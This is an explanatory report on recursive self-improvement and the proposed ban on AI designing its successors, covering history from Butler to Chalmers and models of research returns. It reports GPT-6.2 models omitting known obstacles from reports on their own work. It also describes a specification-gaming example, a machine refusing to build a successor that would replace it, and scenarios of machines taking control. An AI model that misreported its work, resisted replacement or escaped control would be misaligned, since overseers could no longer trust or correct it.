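# Should robots be allowed to build and improve other robots? Recursive self-improvement and the limits proposed on it

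## What the proposal forbids, and the terms it uses

One proposed limit on robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) would forbid machines to design, build or improve their own successors. A successor here means any machine or AI system that an earlier one helped to design, build or train. People who favour the limit fear a runaway process in which each generation of machines produces a better one, more quickly than the one before it did, until no person can follow or change what is happening.

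Versions of the rule appear in research interviews, bills and speeches, and they do not all forbid the same thing. In an interview with Creighton (2019), *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*, Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind, raised the option of restricting an AI system's ability to produce other AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by taking actions), but immediately rejected it. By contrast, Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported a broader and vaguer proposal from Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, who called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

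The rule "machines must not make machines" would, if read literally, also close many factories that nobody worries about. It therefore helps to split the making of machines into separate acts before judging the rule.

### Four acts a rule might forbid

The most familiar way for robots to build robots is to manufacture them to a human design. In this report, a robot is a machine with a body that senses and acts in the physical world, while software alone is an AI system. On an assembly line, for example, a robot arm fits the motor into another robot arm. Engineers designed the new arm, chose its parts and wrote the program that moves the old one. The old arm contributes only labour, and people could build the same product by hand, though more slowly. This is ordinary factory work, so a rule against it would be a rule against automation in general, which is a separate issue.

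In self-replication, or copying, a machine or program makes a working copy of itself. A computer worm does this when it sends its files from an infected computer to a new one. Self-replication is much harder for physical machines. Some 3D printers can print many of the plastic parts for another printer of the same model, but a person still has to buy the motors and assemble it. Copies can do a lot of damage if there are enough of them, but later copies need not be any more capable than the first.

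Designing a successor is a bigger step, because the machine decides what the next machine will be. For example, a manufacturer might ask an AI system to design next year's robot vacuum cleaner, leaving it to pick the wheels, place the sensors and write the control program. A World Economic Forum article (2015) describes a similar experiment with physical robots, in which a "mother" robot created "children", some with shapes and movements that a human engineer would probably not have considered. The children were too simple to create robots themselves. The researchers saw no reason why later children could not go further, and did not think the work too dangerous to pursue.

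The remaining act is improving the design process. Suppose a company has an AI system rewrite the program that trains all its AI systems, so that training takes half as long. The rewrite doesn't produce a new product, but every later system arrives sooner. If those systems are also better at rewriting the training program, they will shorten the wait again. Small versions of this already happen. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reports that Claude's rewrites of training code ran 3 times faster than the original in mid-2025 and that later ones ran 52 times faster. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* places this result among "narrow optimisation tasks".

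The fear is mostly about machines that improve the ability to design machines, because each round of improvement makes the next easier and the description doesn't specify where the process stops. Manufacture and copying only produce more machines, while designing a successor produces a better machine once.

Even improving the design process is unremarkable as long as people are running it. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, draws a useful distinction between "weak" and "strong" recursion in *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional. Weak recursion is when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers write software with software. Strong recursion is when a technology can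 plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. As far as Ball knows, no technology has ever done this. He thinks it would be a bad idea to let AI develop its successors with little or no practical oversight, and he supports laws against it. He also thinks it would be a mistake to ban AI as an input to better AI.

Readers can accept Ball's point about drafting even if they disagree with Ball about the policy. A ban on using AI to improve AI would cover what the whole industry does every day, while a ban on letting AI plan and run the development of its successor without people would, if Ball reads the evidence correctly, cover nothing known to exist yet. Most of the serious disagreement falls between these two wordings, and is about how much of the deciding people still do and which of the four acts a machine performs.

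### How people make an AI system, and where AI comes in

"AI building AI" is more like running a research laboratory than like a robot working at a bench, and most of the work happens on computers.

A modern AI chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Researchers choose the overall design, gather and clean an enormous body of text, and run a training program that sets the numbers automatically. The program has the system repeatedly predict the next piece of text, and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to improve the prediction. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a later stage that is very important to this subject, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The system attempts problems whose answers a program can check automatically, as it can in mathematics and coding,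 and training then makes the kinds of text that led to correct answers more likely. After that, people test the result, look for weaknesses and decide what to try next. Before any big training run, they also run many small experiments to find out which design, data and settings are worth the money.

All of this uses compute, the computer chips and running time needed to train, run and experiment on AI systems. Compute is scarce, so developers must ration it. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might use half of them to train its next model and split the rest between researchers' experiments and the AI assistants that write the laboratory's code. Having the assistants do more of the research would require more chips to run them.

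"AI building AI" then means that AI systems do some of these jobs. Even Pickering (2026), a sceptic, accepts in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement* that current systems generate training data, rank and filter outputs, write and debug the code for future models, and help to find weaknesses and devise new tests. He denies that this amounts to self-improvement, because people still choose the objectives and set up the training loop from outside. That is a reasonable description of who does which job now, but it is weaker as a prediction, since people could hand over the remaining jobs too.

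Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is supposed to be. Kumar, in his conversation with Creighton, distinguished ordinary training, in which a system gets better at a task, from a system changing its own design. He said the AI systems of 2019 needed a human to supply new code and a new training algorithm for the second. AI systems now write much of that code, but a model that does so is usually helping to produce another model with different parameters, which its developer will train, name and release. It is usually not altering its own parameters while it works. The most accurate answer to Salvaggio's question is probably the line of models together with the company's tools and staff, so "successor" is a safer word than "self" for the model being built.

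### Recursive self-improvement, intelligence explosion and alignment

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes a better AI system, which then makes a still better one, with people doing less and less of the work. Financial Express illustrates it with a system that becomes 10 percent smarter and, in theory, 10 percent faster at making itself smarter. At that rate, if the first successor takes 12 months, the second takes just under 11, the third just under 10, and the ninth less than six. The example depends heavily on the assumption that every gain in ability produces an equal gain in research speed.

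People who use the term "recursive self-improvement" disagree on how much human involvement it allows. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses it for "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In June 2026, his company used it for the point at which AI systems can design and build their successors with little human input, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The definition in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* is stricter and allows no human intervention.

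People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define it differently. It is already under way by Amodei's wording, but not by the strictest one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and, KSL reports, concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. There may also be no clear starting point. The Institute for Security and Technology, whose *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to work out how governments and developers should respond, expects recursive self-improvement to arrive through many compounding improvements rather than one breakthrough.

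Discussions of recursive self-improvement often mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds people at nearly every kind of mental work. Recursive self-improvement is a way of increasing ability rather than a level of ability like AGI. An AI system could in principle be very good at machine-learning research but bad at comforting a friend, so it might be able to improve itself without being AGI.

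An intelligence explosion is a further hypothesis. The mathematician Irving John Good proposed in 1965 that machines designing better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. This is a claim about where the process leads and how fast, so someone can accept that AI will help build better AI without accepting that an explosion will follow. Suppose the first successor is 10 percent better than its parent, the next is 5 percent better than that, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine improves on its predecessor, but none is ever even 25 percent better than the original.

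An AI system is aligned when its aims and conduct match what its makers intend. Alignment can fail without any malice. Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) attributes some failures to incomplete goals, weak constraints, or unforeseen strategies that turn out to work. A vacuum cleaner that earns points for every gram of dirt it collects could empty its bag onto the carpet and collect the same dirt again. In a real case, OpenAI's safety document, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the company's GPT-6.2 models were more likely than an earlier model to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work. This is an annoyance in a chatbot, but an AI system that did the same when reporting on the next model's training could give researchers a false picture of what they are about to build.

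### Why the argument moved from robots to software

People first imagined the rule for robots, and robots are still easier to picture. But even a robot with all the design skill it needs must have metal, motors, chips, electricity and somewhere to work. People can refuse to supply any of these, and each takes time to obtain. The robot children of 2015 show how much the hardware still had to improve.

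An AI system has fewer of these obstacles. Developers can copy one by copying its files, and they routinely run many copies of the same model at once, so a literal ban on copying would make it hard to run a popular chatbot. They can change a system by editing its code or data and training it again, without refitting a production line. If the developer publishes the files, other people can copy and alter them, and nobody can recall every copy. A robot's behaviour depends on its control software, so better AI systems could still end up in robots.

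Frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, still depends on data centres full of specialised chips. An AI system that designed a more capable successor would need access to one of these data centres to train it. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so copying a successor can be much easier than creating one, and a rule that suits one of these acts may not suit the other.

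These questions were already current by late 2026. Anthropic said that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company merges into its systems, Scientific American reported. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it "High" for AI self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). The same month, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed controls on AI training and a "power to stop" among the gaps that Britain needs to fill.

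## The argument that machines will design better machines

People worried about machines breeding better machines, and proposed to stop them, long before anyone built an electronic computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. *Darwin Among the Machines* applied the theory of evolution, which Charles Darwin had published less than four years earlier, to machinery. Butler wrote that the great steamships descended from the lever, and the pocket watch from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. In his account, people do for machines what natural selection does for animals, by keeping and refining the machines that serve them and abandoning the rest.

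Butler expected this to end with self-regulating machines in charge and people in the position of horses and dogs, well fed and owned. The machines in his letter never design anything, though. He noted that they already helped to make other machines, but people still decided what to make. He was inconsistent about how long that would last. At one point he wrote that the birth of new machines would always remain in human hands, and a few lines later that machines might develop reproductive organs of their own, because people would profit from it. He wanted every machine destroyed at once, and argued that if this was impossible, people were already slaves.

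It is hard to tell how much he was joking, and two years later he published another letter that treated machines as extensions of the human body. But he returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In it, a professor persuades the people of a remote country that machines will eventually replace them, and they destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years.

The novel also answers the objection that machines can't reproduce. Red clover needs bumblebees to carry its pollen, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, so a machine that needs factory workers to build it might count as reproducing too. The comparison works better for copying than for design, because an engineer plans the next machine, while a bumblebee only carries pollen.

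Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, cited *Erewhon* when he discussed the subject on a BBC radio programme. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), he thought that machines, once they began to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing thought this would happen quickly as the machines learned, whereas Butler had imagined it happening over ages through humans breeding the machines.

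Turing's plan for building an intelligent machine, published the year before, was to write a program resembling a child's mind and then educate it. He had estimated that writing an adult mind directly would take about sixty programmers fifty years. His plan requires the machine to improve by learning, but it does not require the machine to design a better one.

### Von Neumann's threshold

It is reasonable to doubt whether any machine could build a machine better than itself. A machine that makes parts is normally more complicated than the parts, because it has to contain both the instructions for making them and the equipment to carry out those instructions. If this holds for everything machines make, each generation should be simpler than its parent, and the line should eventually end.

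The mathematician John von Neumann considered this problem in lectures in the late 1940s, published in 1966 after his death. He pointed out that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and that over long periods evolution has produced far more complicated descendants. He concluded that automata (machines that run by themselves according to rules) can make only simpler automata if they are below a certain level of complexity, but above that level can make automata as complex as themselves or more so. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, writes that von Neumann came to his design for a self-reproducing machine by looking for machines that could get past this "complexity barrier".

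Von Neumann admitted that his notion of complexity was vague, and complexity isn't the same as ability. Adding a thousand useless gears to a clock makes it more complex but no better at telling the time. So the threshold removes one reason to think machines could never design better machines, but it gives little reason to think they will.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, who had worked under Turing as a wartime codebreaker, made the positive argument. In 1958 and 1959 he spent a few weeks at IBM, partly to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for the company, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a sufficiently good machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow.

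Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how people might get there. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a human baby would cost many times more, but one equal to the baby Isaac Newton would cost only a little more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" he meant that science would advance far faster than it ever had. The main machines would also design low-grade robots that took orders from people. The robots' brains would probably sit in the main machines and communicate continually with their bodies.

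Good (1965) gave the famous version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

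An ultraintelligent machine is defined as one that beats every person at every intellectual activity, so it must beat every engineer at designing machines. It is less obvious that it could design something better than itself. The unstated reason is probably that people designed it. If it is the best machine they could build, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to build something better than itself.

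This argument gives good reason to expect one more machine, but Good compared his machine with any single person, and large teams design computers. A machine could be a better engineer than anyone alive and still be a worse designer than a company of 5,000 engineers. Running many copies of it might make up the difference, if people had enough computers. For an intelligence explosion, each new machine would also have to be enough of an improvement to produce another worthwhile improvement, and Good gave no argument that this would continue.

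Good also had to assume that people could build an ultraintelligent machine at all. If they could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. In a 1962 essay he acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but bet against it. His dates were too early. He guessed 1978 in that essay, and in the 1965 paper he thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive before the end of the century. The missed dates count against Good as a forecaster, but not much against his argument, which concerns what would happen once such a machine existed.

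Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out this condition when they quote him. They would depend on the machine for the method of controlling it, and could trust that method only if the machine was already cooperative.

In 1962, I. J. Good noticed another difficulty that later writers took up. A selfish machine might not want to design a much better one, because the better one would replace it. Good's solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. That would remove its reason to refuse, but people would also lose the chance to compare the old machine with the new one before switching the new one on.

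Reports that Good later became a pessimist go back to one document, a short autobiography he wrote in 1998 to accept a computing award. The filmmaker James Barrat, who visited Good's friends after his death, got a copy from Good's former assistant and describes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The 1965 paper had opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the autobiography, Good wrote in the third person that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over. Nobody read the autobiography aloud at the ceremony. The IEEE Computer Society's profile of Good confirms the 1998 award but doesn't include the passage.

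The report is probably true, since Barrat quotes the text and names the person who gave it to him, but we have only his word for it. Good's change of mind was smaller than Barrat suggests when he calls it a U-turn. In 1959 Good had already written that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He seems to have changed his mind about which outcome was more likely, but nothing in the passage suggests that he had come to doubt the explosion itself.

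### A threshold, a singularity and a quarrel about where it would happen

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar prediction in *Scientific American* in 1966. He expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin once people had written programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement. He added that the machine would also improve its model of itself. This requirement makes sense, because a program that can't tell which of its parts is limiting its performance has to try changes at random, as evolution does.

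The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known name, the "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the word for the point at which machines or enhanced humans become more intelligent than people and the old ways of predicting the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. His main argument was an analogy based on speed. Animals adapt through natural selection, which tests changes in the real world over generations. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that minds able to run such tests even faster would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals, and that they would use some of that speed to create still more intelligent minds.

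Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. He also doubted that laws could prevent such machines, because any advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first. He argued from incentives and didn't test this claim against any actual treaty or ban.

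He did describe how the runaway might not happen. Hardware would become very powerful and then stop improving, because designers couldn't automate the increasingly complicated work of improving it. In this account, design work gets harder faster than designers get better, and most serious objections to the explosion are versions of this idea.

Even people who expected an intelligence explosion disagreed about what it would look like. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, spent several weeks debating on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Both thought machine intelligence would transform the world, and Hanson was willing to imagine an economy that doubled in weeks or months.

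Yudkowsky thought a small team's AI system could go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful before the rest of the world responded. He argued that a system that can rewrite its own design can use each improvement immediately to find the next, and that a few important insights about how to build minds might be worth more than all its competitors' resources. Hanson thought that being capable mostly means having a huge number of separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and that no single group produces more than a tiny share of them. Because companies buy, sell and copy what they need, he thought even very fast growth would be spread across many of them, as in the industrial revolution.

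Economic history mostly supports Hanson, though Yudkowsky could reply that it contains no technology that did its own designing, which is the case in dispute. Several companies now have AI systems of roughly similar ability, which fits Hanson's picture better, but Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens after an AI system takes over most of the design work. In a later paper, Yudkowsky still gave a section to "local versus distributed" explosions and described the economics of the process as an open problem. The answer affects how much warning people would get, because they would see the whole economy speeding up in Hanson's scenario, while the important events in Yudkowsky's might take place inside one building.

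### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used AI for a machine of human-level intelligence, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
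3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. He qualifies each line of the argument with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it. He allowed for a much longer timeline than Vinge did. In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) summarises Chalmers as saying that AI might take centuries to arrive and that each later step might take decades.

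Chalmers argued that there will be AI because evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and people, who do understand something, should eventually be able to match it. His step from AI to AI+ assumes that people will build AI by a method they can extend. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't lead to superhuman children. People can extend AI training, however, by running it for longer, on more computers and with better designs.

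The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a system designs a machine 10 percent more intelligent than itself. If the thesis holds, the machine's own design will be 10 percent more intelligent again, and the 25th successor will be nearly eleven times as intelligent as the original system, assuming intelligence can be measured in such ratios. If the gains halve each time, as in the earlier example where the total gain never reached 25 percent, the machines keep improving but there is no explosion. Unlike Good's argument, Chalmers's distinguishes between these cases.

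The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained, in a review on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but only as levels of intelligence, and people disagree about what intelligence is and whether a single scale can measure it. Chalmers avoided this problem by basing the argument on some ability that amplifies itself, so that a machine with more of it is better at producing machines with more of it. Skill at designing AI systems is the obvious candidate. The argument also needs the abilities people care about, such as skill in science or warfare, to rise along with the self-amplifying one. If they don't, the process could produce machines that keep getting better at designing AI but no better at anything else.

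Possible defeaters include wars, natural disasters and limits on how intelligent any machine can be. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the defeater most likely to matter. People might choose to stop the process, or the machines might not want to build successors, which is the difficulty Good had raised with his selfish machine. A rule against machines designing their successors would also be a defeater, so Chalmers's argument is compatible with the rule working. If Vinge's claim about competition is correct, however, the rule would be unlikely to work.

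### Whether a program can write a better program

One objection is that a program can write only programs simpler than itself, so a machine that designs machines must always produce inferior ones. If this were true, the argument would fail at the first successor. The objection is a software version of the doubt that von Neumann addressed.

One standard measure of a program's complexity is the length of the shortest program that would produce it. By that measure, a program that runs without outside input can't write anything much more complex than itself, because the original program is already a recipe for whatever it writes.

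But a short recipe can produce something very capable. Suppose a short program generates every possible program up to a certain length, makes them all play chess against each other with a minute for each move, and keeps the winner. Running it would take far longer than the age of the universe, but the winner would be excellent at chess, even though the program that found it can't play. In the technical sense, the winner is hardly more complex than the program that found it. The theorem limits complexity, whereas the intelligence explosion is about ability. The theorem also applies only to a program with no outside input, and AI systems learn from enormous collections of text and from the results of experiments.

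Critics have made a related argument from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that no computer could solve the large ones exactly. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who worked on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that an intelligence explosion requires only programs that do vastly better than people, who can't solve such problems exactly either.

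A more practical version of the objection, based on experience, is harder to dismiss. Hall describes a widespread view among AI researchers that unlimited self-improvement is a "bootstrap fallacy". For fifty years, researchers had built programs that were supposed to improve themselves, but the programs had stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. The best known, AM and Eurisko, came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted, but they also stopped improving after a promising start. Hall adds that no animal or individual human improves itself without limit.

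Hall thought the best answer was to point to the scientific community. Individual scientists forget things, grow old and die, but the community keeps learning and has replaced ideas that once seemed obvious with better ones. If people can build a machine as intelligent as a person, they can build many and organise them into a similar community. This argument persuades me-too sceptics only up to a point, because science has also kept growing in staff and equipment, and it isn't clear how much of its progress came from scientists getting better at research.

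Hall also separated the limit on what a machine can learn from the speed at which it works. He estimated that, if hardware kept improving at its usual rate, a human-level program would run a thousand times faster after ten years on hardware of the same cost. It could then write a well-researched book in two or three hours without having improved its own design. So a limit on self-improvement wouldn't keep AI systems working at human speed.

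### Whether the gains would continue

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that AI systems may improve, but disputes the claim that recursive self-improvement will make their general intelligence grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a break in human history. He argues that such sustained growth would be extraordinary, that believing in it therefore requires strong evidence, and that Chalmers and others haven't provided it.

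He has several reasons for expecting growth to slow down. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The computer industry kept doubling the number of components on a chip for decades, but by the 2010s this took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Adding resources may also increase intelligence only weakly. In chess and some other fields, computing power has had to multiply repeatedly to produce fairly steady gains in performance.

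Bottlenecks can also limit how much AI systems speed up development. Suppose that AI systems instantly do 90 percent of the work of developing a successor, while the remaining 10 percent, such as waiting for experiments or new chips, takes as long as before. Development is then ten times faster, and smarter systems won't make it any faster until someone speeds up the rest.

Chalmers had considered diminishing returns, and thought returns might well increase instead. He argued that small differences between human designers can have large effects, since Turing's abilities helped produce the computer and an average person's would not have. This is weak evidence for the proportionality thesis, because it is a single example from the early days of a field, when important ideas were still to be found, whereas the thesis has to hold for one successor after another. Thorstad is right that such a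 large conclusion needs better support.

But his objections don't show that the thesis is false. The best reply is that the supply of researchers would grow too. Chips kept improving even as ideas got harder to find, because the industry hired more researchers. Human researchers take decades to raise and educate, but a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has a computer to run it on. Even as the problems get harder, progress speeds up if each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires, and slows down if it adds less. The growth equations in the next section make this condition exact.

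Thorstad's arguments are strongest against the claim that machines will become many times more intelligent than people. A few rounds of improvement before the slowdown he expects could still produce AI systems that their makers couldn't understand or control.

Von Neumann's threshold and the example of evolution make it hard to maintain that machines can never design better machines, but Good's definition guarantees very little about how much better they would be. The arguments from principle leave one premise in doubt, Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which is empirical. Researchers can investigate it by measuring how much a more capable AI system speeds up the development of its successor, and whether that effect grows or shrinks with each generation.

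## The mathematics of self-improvement

A short equation shows when self-improvement speeds up and when it slows down. Let A stand for the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much. Suppose that A grows at a rate of

g × A^p

where g sets the starting speed and p determines what happens to the growth rate as the software gets better.

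The value of p depends on whether research effort, which grows as the software improves, rises faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. If effort rises faster, p is positive and growth accelerates. If difficulty rises faster, p is negative and growth slows. If they rise at the same rate, p is zero and the software keeps doubling at regular intervals.

Three hypothetical companies each take 12 months to double the level of their software for the first time and differ only in p.

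| p | First five doublings (months) | Time to a 1,000-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1, 6.0 | just over 5 years |
| 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| −0.25 | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2, 24.0 | nearly 25 years |

Early on, it would be hard to tell these companies apart. They finish their second doubling after about 22, 24 and 26 months, and real measurements of software progress are much too rough to detect such a small difference. Even the company with p at −0.25 still improves its software 1,000-fold within a working lifetime, without buying more chips.

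At p = 0.25, each doubling takes about 16 percent less time than the one before, so an infinite number of doublings fits into about 75 months, at which point A is infinite. The equation gives this physically impossible result because it keeps p constant forever. A real chip can carry out only so many operations a second, and there must be some limit to what software can do with them. As the software approaches that limit, p has to fall.

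So the practical effect depends on how much the software improves before p falls. Suppose p stays at 0.25 for five doublings and then drops to −0.25. The software becomes 32 times better in about 44 months, and after that the doublings take 6 months, then 7, then 8.5. Because progress slows down, this never meets the strict definition of an explosion, though that might matter little to the people living through it.

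Models of this kind are older than the current AI boom. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published one in 1985 and called the moment when the curve becomes infinite the "infinity point". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the effort that goes into improving a system by the system's resistance to improvement, which he called recalcitrance. His ratio compares the same two things as p. More recent work has tried to use measurements in the comparison.

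### Returns to research

Researchers can't measure p directly, but they can estimate a closely related number called the returns to research, which economists usually write as r. It is the number of times AI software doubles each time the total research effort ever put into it doubles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

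To connect r to p, suppose that AI systems do all the research and that doubling the level of the software is as good as doubling the number of researchers. If r is 1, each doubling of the software takes twice as much work as the last, but the research staff is also twice as large, so the doubling takes the same time and p is 0. If r is 1.33, each doubling takes only 1.68 times as much work as the last, and the doubled staff finishes it in 84 percent of the time, as in the company with p at 0.25. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work, so the doubled staff needs 19 percent longer, and p is −0.25. In general, p equals 1 − 1/r, and the loop speeds up only if r is greater than 1.

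Eth and Davidson estimated r by dividing the growth rate of software progress by the growth rate of research effort. Their roughest estimate covers computer algorithms in general. For problems with large amounts of data, the typical family of algorithms became 28 percent more efficient per year. The number of American programmers and computing graduates grew by about 7 percent per year over several decades. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, a figure they urged readers to treat with particular caution.

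Eth and Davidson had better data for language models. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, though anything from 5 to 14 months fitted its data. Such estimates measure only efficiency and leave out gains from giving models new abilities. After allowing for those gains, Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4. That range is not unusually high for the computer industry. Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI and about 7 for computing hardware over a longer period.

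But AI researchers made this progress while their supply of chips was growing very fast. More chips let them run more and larger experiments, and each new scale of computing made new discoveries easy because nobody had tried to design algorithms for it before. A loop that improves only software would get neither benefit, so Eth and Davidson cut their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the stock of chips stays the same.

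The two ends of this range lead to very different futures. At r = 2, a first doubling of 12 months is followed by doublings of 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three and a half years. At r = 0.5, the next doublings take 24, 48 and 96 months. Forethought's report nevertheless concludes that a software intelligence explosion (an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips) is at least decently likely if AI systems take over all AI research and nobody intervenes. That seems a little more confident than the numbers justify. The dividing line is 1, and the range runs from half that value to double it, so it fits even odds about as well.

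Software can't improve forever, so r must eventually drop to zero. Eth and Davidson saw no reason to expect the limit to lie just above the level of human researchers. Humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and they expect an AI system able to take over all AI research to use far more computation in training than a human brain does while growing up, so there should be a lot of waste to remove. This is a decent argument that software can improve a great deal, but it gives little indication of when r will fall below 1, which could happen long before software reaches its limit. In a later model, Davidson and Houlden treat the distance to the limit as a separate unknown, alongside the initial speed-up from automating research, the tendency of parallel researchers to get in each other's way, and r.

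### Work that still needs people

All of this assumes that AI systems do every part of the research. Suppose instead that a project takes 100 days, and AI systems can do 90 days' worth of it ten times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 9, but the other 10 don't change, so the project takes 19 days and the company works about 5.3 times faster rather than ten. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If the AI systems did their share a hundred times faster, the total speed-up would still be only about 9.2, and even infinitely fast systems couldn't raise it past 10, the limit Thorstad had in mind when he wrote about bottlenecks.

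The ceiling rises if AI systems learn to do more of the work. If people's share of the project falls from 10 percent to 5, the ceiling doubles from 10 to 20. How fast AI systems do the tasks they can do and how quickly they take over the rest therefore both matter, and a single number like A doesn't distinguish between them.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), who works at the research organisation GovAI, objects that earlier models treat research effort as just a quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, which seems right, because copying a system that can't choose promising experiments doesn't improve its choices.

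Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, from efficiency, the amount of research they produce per unit of compute on those tasks. Each has its own returns, and an explosion requires both returns to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the company has a huge supply of AI labour that must wait for people to finish the tasks it can't do. If only capability improves, the same AI labour is spread over more tasks, and each gets less of it.

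To estimate the returns to capability, Tadepalli used METR's measurements of the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete with a 50 percent success rate. That length has been doubling every four to seven months. Tadepalli combined this with data on how long research tasks take people to estimate how fast the share left to humans is shrinking. The returns to capability were estimated at 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and the returns to efficiency at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli simulated the model with values drawn from the plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49 percent of the runs.

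On these figures, the shortage of tasks that AI systems can do is probably not the main obstacle. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the runs. No runs exploded in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate of progress differ by a factor of about ten, so the results depend heavily on a rate that nobody has measured well.

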